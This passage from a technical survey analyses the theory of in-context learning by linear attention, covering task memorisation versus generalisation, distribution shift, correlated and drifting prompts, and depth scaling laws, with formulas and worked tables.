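For the case in the table, this is 0.63. Simulations with a tiny fixed penalty followed the growing curve instead. A penalty that increases with α would prevent the growth, but Lu and colleagues leave open whether there is a good reason to choose one.

When the tasks outnumber the dimensions and τ > 1, both orders of the limits give

σ² + σ²κ/((κ − 1)(τ − 1)).

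For κ = τ = 2 and σ² = 0.1 this is 0.3. Lu and colleagues also find settings in which the error on old tasks has a minimum at a finite prompt length. When κ = τ < 1, this error grows without limit as the prompts get longer, because infinitely long prompts reduce the number of weights that affect the fit from d² to dk, and at κ = τ there are exactly dk prompts.

### From memorising tasks to generalising

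With unlimited pretraining prompts, the gap between the errors on new and old tasks is

Q − P = average of q²(1 − r)/(r + q)².

As κ grows, all the eigenvalues r approach 1 and the gap shrinks to zero. Their variance is 1/κ, so the gap's leading term is 2q²/((1 + q)³κ). With a finite number of prompts, the gap still falls as 1/κ, but with a larger constant.

For the worked example (N = 2d, σ² = 0.25), unlimited prompts give the following risks:

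| κ = k/d | Old tasks | New tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Nothing abrupt happens at κ = 1 here. The transition becomes sharp only when α and τ both go to infinity with their ratio fixed. Then the gap is

(1 − κ) (1 + (σ²/(1 + σ²)) α/τ) for κ < 1, and zero for κ > 1.

(The preprint defines the ratio in this formula as τ/α, but its general result gives α/τ.)

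When k < d, 1 − κ is the average fraction of a new task vector's squared length that lies outside the subspace spanned by the k pretraining task vectors. The layer learns to discard everything outside that subspace. Once k exceeds d, the pretraining task vectors span the whole space, so the layer has nothing to discard.

"Memorisation" in this model therefore means only that the layer stores the directions in which the tasks vary, not the individual tasks. With κ = 0.5, it treats any combination of the listed vectors much like the vectors themselves.

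### The Bayes predictor that knows only the list

A predictor that does store the individual tasks makes a useful comparison. Suppose it knows the k vectors and assumes that every prompt uses one of them. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate of w is a weighted average of the listed vectors, and the weight of w_j is proportional to

exp( −(1/2σ²) Σ (y_i − w_j·x_i)² ).

Vectors that fit the prompt badly get exponentially small weights. Lu and colleagues call the predictor that uses these weights the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, and no predictor does better on old tasks. When N and k grow in proportion to d, the weights concentrate on the vector that generated the prompt, so the excess risk goes to zero. In the worked example, the estimator's risk on old tasks is 0.25, less than half that of linear attention with a long list of tasks.

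On a new task, the weights concentrate on whichever listed vector fits best. In high dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so even the best one is at a squared distance of about 2d from w. This adds about 2 to the risk, twice as much as always answering zero would add.

Adding tasks to the list hardly helps the memorising predictor, because a listed vector is likely to lie close to a new w only if k is exponentially large in d. *In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, a 2024 workshop paper by Lu, Letey and colleagues, estimates that this predictor's gap falls as κ^(−2/d), compared with 1/κ for linear attention. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many tasks for linear attention, but 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many for the memorising predictor in 100 dimensions.

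Linear attention generalises better here because it is less flexible. Its d² weights cannot represent a list of separate points, so the fit has to use a rule that also works between and beyond them. This inflexibility is a disadvantage on old tasks.

### Tasks that share a low-dimensional structure

The transition occurs at k = d because the tasks vary in all d directions. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025) place all task vectors in a random subspace of dimension p, which moves the transition to k = p. Once the number of distinct tasks exceeds p, the errors on old tasks and on new tasks from the subspace are equal when pretraining prompts are long.

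Their formulas apply to noiseless outputs, long pretraining prompts and τ > 1. Let c be the smaller of p/d and k/d. For test prompts of length M, the risks are

```
old tasks:                 E  =  c (d/M) (1 + (1 − c)/(τ − 1))
new tasks, any direction:  1 − 2c + (1 + M/d) E
```

When τ is large and p < k, the risk on old tasks is p/M, compared with d/M for unrestricted tasks. The layer computes h and then projects it onto the subspace, which removes both the error and any signal in the other d − p directions. The table shows this trade-off for M = 4d, τ = 5 and k > p.

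| p/d | Tasks from the subspace | Tasks in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The layer can learn this projection only because finite pretraining prompts put a small random error into every direction of h. If h were exactly w in every pretraining prompt, it would never leave the subspace, so the data would not constrain how Γ treats the other directions, and gradient descent would leave those weights at their random starting values. The error acts like a penalty of order 1/α and pushes the unneeded weights towards zero.

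Takanami and colleagues tested this with d = 40, using 60 distinct tasks and 2,400 prompts. For every p < d, pretraining on the exact w did not reduce the error on new tasks from the subspace, whereas pretraining on finite prompts reduced it further as the prompts grew longer. The outputs had only tiny noise. With more noise, the meaningless weights described above reappear, and the error they cause in predictions on tasks outside the subspace grows as √α.

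The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step. Its predictions closely matched simulations at d = 60 and d = 40.

### The error peak as a phase transition

Kim and colleagues study the peak at τ = 1 with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe transitions such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron. The theory follows one quantity, the order parameter, that is positive on one side of a transition and zero on the other. Here it is the effective penalty ξ. Multiplying the equation for ξ by ξ gives

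ξ² m(q + ξ) − (1 − τ)ξ − τλ = 0,

which is the condition for a potential V(ξ) to be flat. For small ξ and finite prompts, this potential is approximately

V(ξ) = m(q)ξ³/3 − (1 − τ)ξ²/2 − τλξ.

In the comparison with a magnet, ξ corresponds to the magnetisation, τ to the temperature and τλ to an external magnetic field. Without a penalty, ξ falls to zero in proportion to 1 − τ as τ approaches 1 from below, and stays at zero above 1. At τ = 1, ξ grows as √λ. The reciprocal of the potential's curvature is 1/|1 − τ|, the same factor that makes the test error diverge.

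ξ tracks the share of directions in weight space that the pretraining data do not constrain. For finite prompts, this share is about 1 − τ below the peak. For infinitely long prompts, it is 1 minus the smallest of τ, κ and 1, because k tasks constrain at most dk weights. If κ < 1 and the prompts are long but finite, ξ is therefore already small, of order q, once τ exceeds κ. Kim and colleagues call the region κ < τ < 1 a pseudogap. They also fitted Γ to simulated pretraining data and found the same boundaries.

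Kim and colleagues trace the peak at τ = 1, where the error is infinite, to fluctuations in Γ from one pretraining set to another. The average Γ is well behaved there, and a simpler calculation that ignores the correlated variation in Γ has no singularity. Averaging the matrices from many independent pretraining runs would therefore remove much of the peak.

The transition in Landau theory occurs as the number of prompts varies, and is distinct from the change from memorising to generalising at κ = 1. The two coincide at κ = τ = 1 when the prompts are infinitely long. The smallest eigenvalues of R then reach zero, m(ξ) grows as 1/√ξ, and ξ vanishes as (1 − τ)² rather than 1 − τ.

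### How the error changes during training

The limits above describe the weights at the end of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* follows the weights during training on a given finite data set. The loss is quadratic in the weights, so gradient flow has an exact solution. Along each eigenvector of the loss's curvature matrix, the distance from the final value shrinks as e^(−ht), where h is the eigenvalue and t is the training time. Training therefore first fits the directions with large eigenvalues, which the data determine well, and only later those with small eigenvalues, where fitting the noise does the most damage. Stopping early limits this damage, much as a ridge penalty does.

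In one experiment, d = 10, N = 100 and the outputs are noiseless. With ten prompts, the training error falls almost to zero, but the test error rises from the start. With 100 prompts, the test error falls throughout training. Without a penalty, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue at T = d² is about 10⁻⁷, and the gap between training and test error peaks at this value of T.

The paper describes the change between ten and 100 prompts as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. Every prompt in this model has its own task, so the number of tasks k rises with the number of prompts T. At T = 10 there are as many tasks as dimensions but only a tenth as many prompts as weights. The layer memorises the outputs of those ten prompts, and more prompts would fix this whether or not they brought new tasks.

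## Test prompts that differ from the pretraining prompts

So far the test prompts have followed the pretraining distribution, except in their length and the choice of tasks. Pretraining affects the prediction only through Γ, and the risk formula holds for any Γ, so we can find the effect of a different test distribution by putting that distribution into the formula and keeping Γ fixed.

### Where each change enters the risk

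Let the test examples have covariance Λ_ex, and let Λ_q be the average of x_query x_queryᵀ, with the query independent of the examples. For a task vector w, the risk is then

```
risk  =  σ²
      +  wᵀ(ΓΛ_ex − I)ᵀ Λ_q (ΓΛ_ex − I) w       squared bias
      +  (1/M) tr(Λ_q ΓΣΓᵀ)                      variance
```

where Σ is the covariance matrix of yx for the test examples. The last column of the table gives the excess risk that remains when the test prompt is very long and Γ = Λ⁻¹.

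| What changes | Where it enters | Excess left on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | w in the bias, and the signal's share of Σ | none |
| Query distribution | Λ_q, which weights both bias and variance | none |
| Covariates | ΓΛ_ex, which no longer equals I | can exceed the signal variance |
| Label rule | the best linear coefficients replace w, and Σ changes | the part of the rule that is not linear |
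| Dependence between examples | the variance, which no longer equals the 1/M term above | none, if the dependence fades quickly |

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that a model's success after a shift may depend on the kind of shift. The table confirms this for one layer of linear attention.

### New task vectors and new queries

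When Λ = I and Γ is a multiple of the identity, the excess risk depends on w only through its length, so changing the direction of w has no effect. Changing the length has little effect on the fraction of signal variance that the layer leaves unexplained. In the worked example (d = 20, N = M = 40, |w|² = 1, σ² = 0.25), that fraction is 39%. If the test tasks have |w|² = 4 instead, it is 36%, and weights tuned for the larger tasks would give the same figure to the nearest percent. Zhang and colleagues make the same point for long prompts, where the prediction approaches w·x_query for any w, even one the pretraining distribution is unlikely to produce.

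They also find that the layer tolerates very general changes in the query, provided the prompt is long. This tolerance requires Γ to be close to Λ⁻¹. In the earlier example with input variances 1.9 and 0.1, the best Γ for ten examples recovers 83% of the first coefficient but only 32% of the second. On a long test prompt, this leaves 5% of the signal variance as error, because the badly estimated coefficient multiplies the input with little variance. If the two variances are swapped in the queries but not in the examples, the estimated coefficients stay the same but the error rises to 44%.

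A query can also depend on the examples. If Γ is a multiple of the identity and the query is perpendicular to every example, the prediction is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues note that Garg and colleagues saw this in trained transformers. Minimum-norm least squares also predicts zero, since the prompt contains no information about that direction.

### Inputs with a different covariance

Now suppose that the examples and the query both have covariance cΛ, with Γ = Λ⁻¹ and a long prompt. The layer's estimate converges to ΓΛ_ex w = cw, so

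excess risk = (c − 1)² × signal variance,

where the signal variance is that of the test outputs. At c = 2 the layer does as badly as always predicting zero, and at c = 3 its excess risk is four times as large. Zhang and colleagues scale the inputs rather than the covariance. Doubling every input means c = 4, which gives an excess risk of nine times the signal variance. Least squares has no such problem, because it computes the covariance from the prompt.

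Shrinkage can hide the problem by partly cancelling the error that a larger c causes. With the weights from the worked example, tuned to 40 examples, the layer recovers 61% of w on a long prompt at c = 1 and 121% at c = 2, so the squared bias falls from 16% of the signal variance to 4%.

Changing the shape of the covariance harms accuracy more than changing its scale. In the two-input case, if the inputs swap variances in both the examples and the queries, the layer overestimates the second coefficient sixfold, and the excess risk on a long prompt is 25 times the signal variance. With Γ = Λ⁻¹ it would be about 300 times. Better pretraining increases this error because Γ then magnifies the direction that had low variance in pretraining by the full factor of ten.

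One proposed fix is to rescale the prediction. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* keeps the pretrained weights fixed while the means, covariances and noise of the test data change, and divides the layer's estimate of w by a single number, the temperature. When the inputs have covariance cΛ and the prompts are long, setting the temperature to c removes the error completely. However, this requires knowing or estimating c, and a single number cannot correct for a swap like the one above.

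### Pretraining on many covariances

Perhaps the layer fails only because it met a single covariance in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues test this idea by giving each pretraining prompt its own diagonal Λ, with independent random entries λ_i. They prove that gradient flow still converges to a global minimum of the expected error. For long prompts, the entries of Γ at that minimum are

γ_i = E[λ_i²] / E[λ_i³].

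In a prompt whose input variance is λ, the layer estimates the coefficient as γλ times its true value, so its error is proportional to λ(γλ − 1)². Setting the γ-derivative of the average error to zero gives the formula.

If the variances are exponentially distributed with mean 1, then γ = 2/6 = 1/3, and the prediction averaged over covariances is a third of the correct value. The layer is right only for coordinates whose variance is 3, and it overestimates the coefficient when the variance is higher.

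Training is not at fault here, because it finds the best Γ there is. The right multiplier for a prompt is 1/λ, which differs from prompt to prompt, and a fixed matrix can only settle on one value. The error that remains, however long the prompts, is

E[λ] − E[λ²]² / E[λ³]

per coordinate, in units of the variance of the task coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is zero only if λ never varies.

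Varied pretraining does help. In the exponential example, the remaining error is a third of the average signal variance. A layer pretrained only on λ = 1 would have γ = 1, and its error on the same test prompts would be three times the average signal variance. Varied pretraining cuts the error ninefold by giving the layer a smaller γ, but the layer still can't adjust γ to each prompt. Larger transformers with softmax attention did better in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

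### Tasks from a different distribution

A new task vector is harmless only if pretraining taught the layer to keep all directions. With few pretraining tasks, or tasks that vary much more in some directions than in others, Γ shrinks the neglected directions. In their 2025 paper on task alignment, Letey and colleagues calculate the cost in the high-dimensional limit. They draw the k pretraining task vectors from a Gaussian with covariance C_train and the test tasks from one with covariance C_test. Inputs, noise and prompt length stay the same. The risk splits into two parts:

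risk = scalar part + tr(C_test K)/d.

The scalar part depends on C_test only through its trace, which is the total strength of the test tasks. The second part, the misalignment error, depends on how the test tasks are spread over directions, and the matrix K gives each direction's weight in this error.

K has a simple form when τ > 1 and the fit has no penalty. As before, R is the covariance of the k listed tasks, with eigenvalues r, and P is the risk on those tasks with unlimited prompts. Let q be the signal variance plus σ², divided by α, which is the variance of the error in each coordinate of h. If C_train and C_test have the same trace,

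```
K            =  q² (R + qI)⁻²  +  P/(τ − 1) · (R + qI)⁻¹

scalar part  =  σ²  +  q × average of [ r²/(r + q)²  +  P/((τ − 1)(r + q)) ]
```

The layer shrinks the coefficient along an eigenvector of R by a fraction q/(r + q), and the first term of K is the resulting squared bias. The second term is random error in Γ from the limited number of prompts. Both terms are largest in the directions where the pretraining tasks varied least. With C_train = C_test = I, they add up to the risk on new tasks in the previous section.

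R itself is random, so Letey and colleagues replace it by quantities that depend only on C_train and κ. In high dimension, (R + zI)⁻¹ behaves like

F(z) = (s C_train + zI)⁻¹, with s = 1 − (1 − z tr F(z)/d)/κ,

and (R + zI)⁻² behaves like minus the derivative of F. The factor s lies between 0 and 1 and tends to 1 as κ grows. In F, a short list of tasks thus acts like a weaker task covariance. If τ < 1, the effective penalty ξ is added to q, which blurs the weak directions further.

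K has the same eigenvectors as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering for τ > 1 and check it numerically for τ < 1. For a test task covariance with fixed eigenvalues, the error is therefore lowest when the directions with the most test variance are also those with the most pretraining variance, and highest when the order is reversed.

The cruder score tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) penalises the same kind of mismatch, but it is computed as if C_train were fully known. In the linear model, tr(C_test K) predicts the error better than either this score or centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between representations. It also ranked the test errors of a small softmax transformer best.

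Bounds can cover more general models than an exact formula, but they give less detail. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds the excess risk by a term that grows with the Wasserstein distance between the pretraining and test distributions of tasks, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. This guarantees that a small shift does limited harm. The exact formula also shows that some shifts reduce the error, which such a bound cannot show.

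### When more tasks hurt and mismatch helps

The table shows the formula's values in a setting that Letey and colleagues simulated: α = 2, τ = 4, σ² = 0.01, and eigenvalues of C_train spaced evenly between 2 and almost 0. The test tasks either follow C_train or lie entirely along its strongest or weakest direction. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.01.

| κ = k/d | Strongest direction | Same as pretraining | Weakest direction |
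|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.46 |

Letey and colleagues show that, for a fixed C_train and a fixed total strength of the test tasks, test error for τ > 1 is lowest when all of that strength is in the strongest pretraining direction, so testing on the pretraining distribution does not give the lowest error.

In the last column, more task diversity raises the error. The layer discards a signal along the weakest direction however many tasks it was pretrained on, so extra tasks do not help there. But they make the fit keep more of the other directions, and the random error in those directions enters the prediction. The scalar part rises from 0.18 in the first row to 0.25 in the last. P also rises, because a longer list of tasks is harder to fit, which makes the estimate of Γ noisier.

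Pretraining on the test distribution is not necessarily best when there are few tasks. Suppose that half the directions carry 90% of the variance of the test tasks, with α, τ and σ² as in the table. One layer is pretrained on tasks from the test distribution, and the other on tasks confined to those high-variance directions, with the same total variance.

| κ = k/d | Matching tasks | Stronger half only |
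|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| unlimited | 0.37 | 0.39 |

With d/2 tasks, the matching list samples every direction badly, while the confined list samples the important half fairly well. The second layer gains more from this better sampling than it loses by giving up 10% of the signal. With unlimited tasks, the restriction has no benefit and still loses that 10%.

Letey and colleagues find the same effect for eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank. When κ is small, the error is lower if the eigenvalues fall somewhat more steeply in pretraining than at test time. If they fall too steeply, the error rises again, and the advantage shrinks as κ grows. The best choice of pretraining tasks therefore depends on how many there are.

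### Test tasks from another subspace

An extreme mismatch leaves some directions out of pretraining altogether. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, draw the pretraining tasks from a Gaussian on an r-dimensional subspace, with Λ = I and unlimited prompts. They then tilt the subspace by an angle θ at test time. With long pretraining and test prompts,

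risk = σ² + r sin²θ.

When the test subspace is at a right angle to the pretraining subspace, the excess is r, the whole signal variance, because the layer discards the part of w outside the pretraining subspace, as it does for the low-rank tasks in the previous section. If the subspace tilts by different angles in different directions, the excess is the sum of the squared sines of those angles.

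Now let each pretraining task come from one of two perpendicular subspaces, with equal probability. The test subspace still lies at an angle θ between them, so the test tasks have zero probability density under the pretraining distribution. Yet the angle no longer matters. When M = N, the excess risk is exactly

r (1 + 2(r + σ²)) / (N + 1 + 2(r + σ²))

for every θ, and it vanishes as N grows. (Kwon and colleagues state the result as the prompt length needed for a given excess, which is this formula solved for N.) With r = 5, no noise and N = 200, the excess is 0.26 at every angle. The layer pretrained on a single subspace has 0.15 at θ = 0 and about 5.1 at a right angle. For K perpendicular subspaces, K replaces the 2 in the formula, so covering more of them requires longer prompts.

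For linear attention, this result depends on whether the pretraining tasks span the test task. The pretraining tasks affect Γ only through their covariance, and tasks drawn from two r-dimensional subspaces have the same covariance as tasks drawn from a single Gaussian spread evenly over all 2r dimensions. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as a benefit of diverse pretraining, but pretraining on the single Gaussian would have worked equally well. A nonlinear transformer could in principle give different results for the two, although the GPT-2 models that Kwon and colleagues trained generalised across angles in the same way.

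Spanning is also a matter of degree. Kwon and colleagues give every direction a small extra variance ε to avoid a degenerate distribution. In the setting above, the layer recovers half of a coefficient in a direction with only this extra variance once N is about r/ε, which is 500,000 examples per prompt for their experimental value ε = 10⁻⁵. With 200 examples, it recovers almost none of the coefficient.

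Fine-tuning can restore the missing directions. Kwon and colleagues consider low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to the frozen weights. A matrix of rank r is enough to extend the single-subspace layer to both subspaces, because the old weights already cover the first. Starting from the optimal single-subspace weights, gradient descent learned the missing subspace in five random runs.

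Rotating the test inputs increases the error far more than rotating the tasks. Suppose the pretraining inputs have variance 1 + ε in r directions and ε in the rest. Γ then multiplies the low-variance directions by about 1/ε. Rotating the test inputs by a right angle, so that the large variance falls on those directions, gives an excess risk of about r/ε². For ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 times the signal variance.

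### Nonlinear labels

Changing only the label rule may add little test error beyond what the new rule's nonlinear part contributes. Suppose the weights from the worked example are tested on outputs sin(w·x) plus noise. The nonlinear part of the sine adds an unavoidable 0.064. If we treat that part as plain noise, the excess error beyond it is 0.19, compared with 0.18 for weights tuned to the sine rule.

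A new rule and a new query distribution can interact badly, because the best linear fit depends on where the inputs lie. For the earlier rule y = x³ with one standard Gaussian input, the model predicts 3x after a long prompt. If the queries are twice as large as the examples, this prediction has a mean squared error of 708, while the best linear predictor for those queries is 12x, with an error of 384. For a linear rule, doubling the query would only scale the error along with the signal.

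If the rule is nonlinear in pretraining as well, the nonlinearity also changes Γ. The nonlinear part of f again adds to the noise, and both task covariances are multiplied by a₁², where a₁ is the coefficient of the linear part of f. Letey and colleagues show in the paper on nonlinear teachers that the rest of the alignment calculation is unchanged. For the sine with σ² = 0.01, the noise relative to the signal rises from 0.01 to 0.20. At α = 2, this raises q relative to the signal from 0.51 to 0.60, so the layer shrinks weak task directions more.

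Any constant in f also acts as noise. If every output is shifted up by 1, ordinary regression fits an intercept and its error barely increases. The linear attention layer's prediction is proportional to the query, with no constant term, so the shift acts as noise of variance 1.

The assumption that w·x is standard normal for every task fails if the tasks vary in only a few directions, so the result does not cover test tasks along a single direction, such as those in two columns of the κ table. In simulations with d = 64, the sine rule gave the same error as a linear rule with correspondingly more noise.

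### Correlated examples

Examples in a real sequence often resemble their neighbours. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, let the inputs at positions a and b have correlation ρ_ab, with independent label noise. If the query is independent of the examples, the correlations matter only through the number

k₂ = (1/M) Σ ρ_ab²,

where the sum runs over all pairs, including a = b. For independent examples k₂ = 1, and any correlation raises it.

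The formula for a fixed step size shows what this number does. With Λ = I and Γ = ηI,

excess risk = |w|² [(1 − η)² + k₂η²(d + 1)/M] + σ²η²d/M.

The average of S is still I, so the bias stays the same. S varies more from prompt to prompt, which multiplies the variance from random inputs by k₂. The label noise is independent across examples, so its part does not change. In high dimension, with the signal variance set to 1, correlated examples are therefore worth

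M_eff = M (1 + σ²)/(k₂ + σ²)

independent ones. Letey and colleagues derive this effective length for a layer that also pretrains on correlated prompts.

Suppose that neighbouring inputs have correlation 0.8 and that the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step. Then k₂ is about 4.5 for a prompt of 400 examples. The prompt is worth about 105 independent examples at σ² = 0.25 and about 235 at σ² = 4. Correlation matters less when there is more label noise, because averaging over similar inputs still averages out independent noise. Ordinary regression with correlated inputs usually depends on the correlations in a more complicated way, often through all the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

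The formula requires correlations to die out within a fixed number of positions. If they extend over a growing share of the prompt, the number of effectively independent examples grows more slowly than d. The errors for different pretraining sets may not then converge to one value. Letey and colleagues leave this case open.

A query correlated with the examples lowers the error. Linear attention weights each output y_i by x_query·Γx_i, so examples similar to the query count for more. If the query in the worked example repeats one of the 40 inputs and the outputs are noiseless, that example alone contributes about 30% of the correct answer. The average prediction then rises from 61% to 89% of the correct answer. Letey and colleagues found in their experiments that softmax attention gains much more from such correlations. They suggest that softmax attention can concentrate its weights on the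 most informative examples, which a single average of y_i x_i cannot do.

### Rules that drift within a prompt

Every case above keeps the rule fixed within a prompt. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, let the task vector drift from one example to the next:

w_i = φ w_(i−1) + e_i,

where e_i is fresh Gaussian noise and φ is at most 1. The query uses the last vector in the sequence, so old examples describe an outdated rule. Plain linear attention gives all examples equal weight. Qin and colleagues compare it with gated linear attention, which multiplies the contribution of an example j steps before the query by β^j. In practical models the gate depends on the data, but their theory uses one fixed forgetting factor β.

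The calculation again needs only fourth moments of Gaussian inputs, and it gives exact pretraining and test errors, even if the drift or the covariance changes at test time. For Λ = I, noiseless outputs and drift that keeps the typical size of w constant, the best Γ leaves the following share of the signal variance:

```
1 − A² / ((d + 2)B + C)

A  =  Σ (βφ)^j
B  =  Σ β^(2j)
C  =  Σ β^(j+l) φ^|j−l|     over pairs j ≠ l
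```

A measures how much one can still learn about the current rule from the weighted examples. B measures the error from random inputs, and C measures the size of the signal that different examples share. The table uses d = 10 and φ = 0.95, with Γ tuned to each prompt length.

| Examples M | Plain linear attention (β = 1) | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
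| 400 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Without forgetting, the prediction eventually becomes useless as the prompt grows, because the old examples outweigh the recent ones. With forgetting, the layer effectively uses only a recent window of examples, so lengthening the prompt doesn't increase the error but soon stops reducing it. Even a predictor given the exact previous task vector would have an error of 1 − φ², or about 0.10.

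A smaller β tracks the drift more closely but averages over fewer examples. When d is large, the best β for long prompts is close to φ. In the ten-dimensional example it is about 0.90, a little below φ. Qin and colleagues trained the layer on ten million prompts with d = 10 and 100 examples each. They used ordinary random starting weights, which their convergence theorem does not cover, and found that the error depends on β as the theory predicts. The best β depends on the rate of drift, so a layer with a fixed β can be badly tuned for test prompts that drift faster or more slowly than the pretraining prompts.

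## Deeper, softmax and kernel predictors

A 12-layer transformer predicts noiseless outputs far better than one layer of linear attention can, so the formulas above miss part of what real networks do. The error can still be calculated, exactly or to a stated approximation, for some richer predictors, including stacks of linear attention layers, softmax attention, and kernel regression.

### One gradient step per layer

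A second layer can improve on the first if the first layer also changes the example columns. Suppose the current coefficients are u. Each example column then holds the residual y_i − u·x_i in place of y_i, and the query column holds the prediction u·x_query. The next layer averages the products of residuals and inputs, which gives the gradient at u instead of at zero. A stack of L layers with the same Γ therefore takes L steps of

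u ← u + Γ(1/M) Σ (y_i − u·x_i) x_i.

In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan obtain this update with a mask that gives the attention sum opposite signs in the example and query columns. For the three-example prompt from the opening, whose correct answer is 3, Γ = I gives predictions of 2, 2.33 and 2.56 after one, two and three layers. Each extra layer removes a third of the remaining error, because S has an eigenvalue of 1/3 in the direction where the estimate is still wrong.

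For noiseless outputs, Λ = I and Γ = ηI, the error in the coefficients after L layers is (I − ηS)^L w. With the signal variance set to 1, the excess risk is the average of

(1 − ηs)^(2L)

over the eigenvalues s of S. In the high-dimensional limit, these follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For M = 2d, the averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴ are 1, 3/2, 11/4 and 45/8. Steps of 2/3 then give

```
one layer:    1 − 2η + (3/2)η²                       =  1/3
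two layers:   1 − 4η + 9η² − 11η³ + (45/8)η⁴         =  5/27
```

(The paper prints (1 + α)⁻² for one layer, which would be 1/9 here. That is only the squared bias, and the paper's own integral gives 1/(1 + α) = 1/3.)

The same step size of 2/3 is best at every depth, as long as all layers share it. The derivative of the average with respect to η is proportional to the average of s(1 − ηs)^(2L−1). Multiplying the Marchenko–Pastur density by s turns it into a semicircle centred at 1 + 1/α, so an odd power of 1 − ηs averages to zero when η = α/(1 + α). The same symmetry gives the benefit of each extra layer. Going from ℓ layers to ℓ + 1 lowers the excess risk by

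(α/(1 + α)) C_ℓ (α/(1 + α)²)^ℓ,

where C_ℓ = 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, … are the Catalan numbers.

If each layer has its own step size, the lowest possible excess risk is 1/(1 + α + … + α^L). For two layers at M = 2d, this minimum is 1/7, reached with step sizes of about 0.45 and 1.26.

| Layers | M = 2d, equal steps | M = 2d, best separate steps | M = d, equal steps | M = d, best separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
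| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.143 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.226 | 0.143 |
| 12 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.161 | 0.077 |

Adding layers reduces the error slowly at M = d because some eigenvalues of S are close to zero, and gradient descent hardly moves along the corresponding eigenvectors. With fewer examples than dimensions, the excess risk cannot fall below 1 − α, the error of minimum-norm least squares.

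The transformer trained by Garg and colleagues had an error below 0.001 at M = 2d. The table shows that twelve equal gradient steps are not accurate enough to explain this, but twelve separately tuned steps are. This does not prove that the transformer uses gradient descent, since other algorithms could be as accurate.

Bordelon and colleagues show that gradient flow keeps the layers' step sizes equal if they start equal. For two layers, however, the equal steps are a saddle point of the noiseless error. Raising one step and lowering the other by the same small amount reduces the error, so training from slightly unequal weights can leave the saddle point for a better solution.

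Label noise limits the benefit of depth. In the worked example (M = 2d, σ² = 0.25), the high-dimensional excess risk with the best step size shared by all layers is 0.385 for one layer, 0.252 for two and 0.214 for three. Ridge regression achieves 0.175, which no number of layers can beat.

### When depth helps

Depth helps in the case above because S differs from Λ. On very long prompts S equals Λ, and one layer with Γ = Λ⁻¹ already has no error. Bordelon and colleagues therefore find that depth doesn't help on long prompts if all prompts share the same covariance, whether or not the input variances are equal.

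Adding layers can even do harm when the test covariance changes. If the pretraining covariance is Λ and the test covariance is cΛ, the excess risk with a long prompt is (c − 1)^(2L) times the signal variance, where L is the number of layers. For c = 1.5, a second layer cuts the excess from 25% of the signal variance to 6%. For c = 3, it raises the excess from 4 times the signal variance to 16 times, because each step overshoots by more than the error it started with.

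Depth helps on long prompts if the covariance varies from prompt to prompt during pretraining, because repeated steps with a small step size converge for many covariances. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed input variances, one layer leaves a third of the average signal variance unexplained, however long the prompts are. Two layers with a shared step size of 0.275 leave 21% unexplained.

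For long prompts, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares one layer that collects all the information from the examples with several layers that each collect a share. The total amount of information, measured as a number of linear combinations of the coefficients, is fixed. Depth has no advantage when the prior on w is Gaussian. The posterior covariance then depends on which combinations the network measures but not on their values, so knowing the early results doesn't help in choosing the later measurements.

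A tree-shaped prior reverses this. Each coordinate is a node in a binary tree, and each task vector combines only the coordinates on one path from the root to a leaf. A tree of depth 10 has 1,023 coordinates but only ten on any such path. A deep network can measure one coordinate per layer and use the result to select the next branch, while a single layer's measurements must all be fixed in advance. The layer-by-layer strategy needs the nonlinear MLP blocks between attention layers, and Raj and Reddy observed it in the transformers they trained. The conclusion that one layer suffices on long prompts depends on the Gaussian prior as well as on the fixed covariance.

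### Scaling laws for depth, width, context and training time

Bordelon and colleagues turn the case of varying covariances into a scaling law, an approximate formula for how the error falls as a network and its training grow. Every prompt has the same input variances λ_k, proportional to k^(−ν), but along randomly rotated directions. The directions after the k-th together contribute a share of the signal variance proportional to k^(−νβ). The network sees only W random combinations of the input coordinates, where W is its width. After training time t, the error behaves like

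```
c_t t^(−β/(2+β))  +  c_W W^(−νβ)  +  c_L L^(−β)  +  c_M M^(−νβ)
```

The sum describes what happens when one resource is limited and the other three are unlimited. It does not give the exact risk of a given network, and its constants are unspecified.

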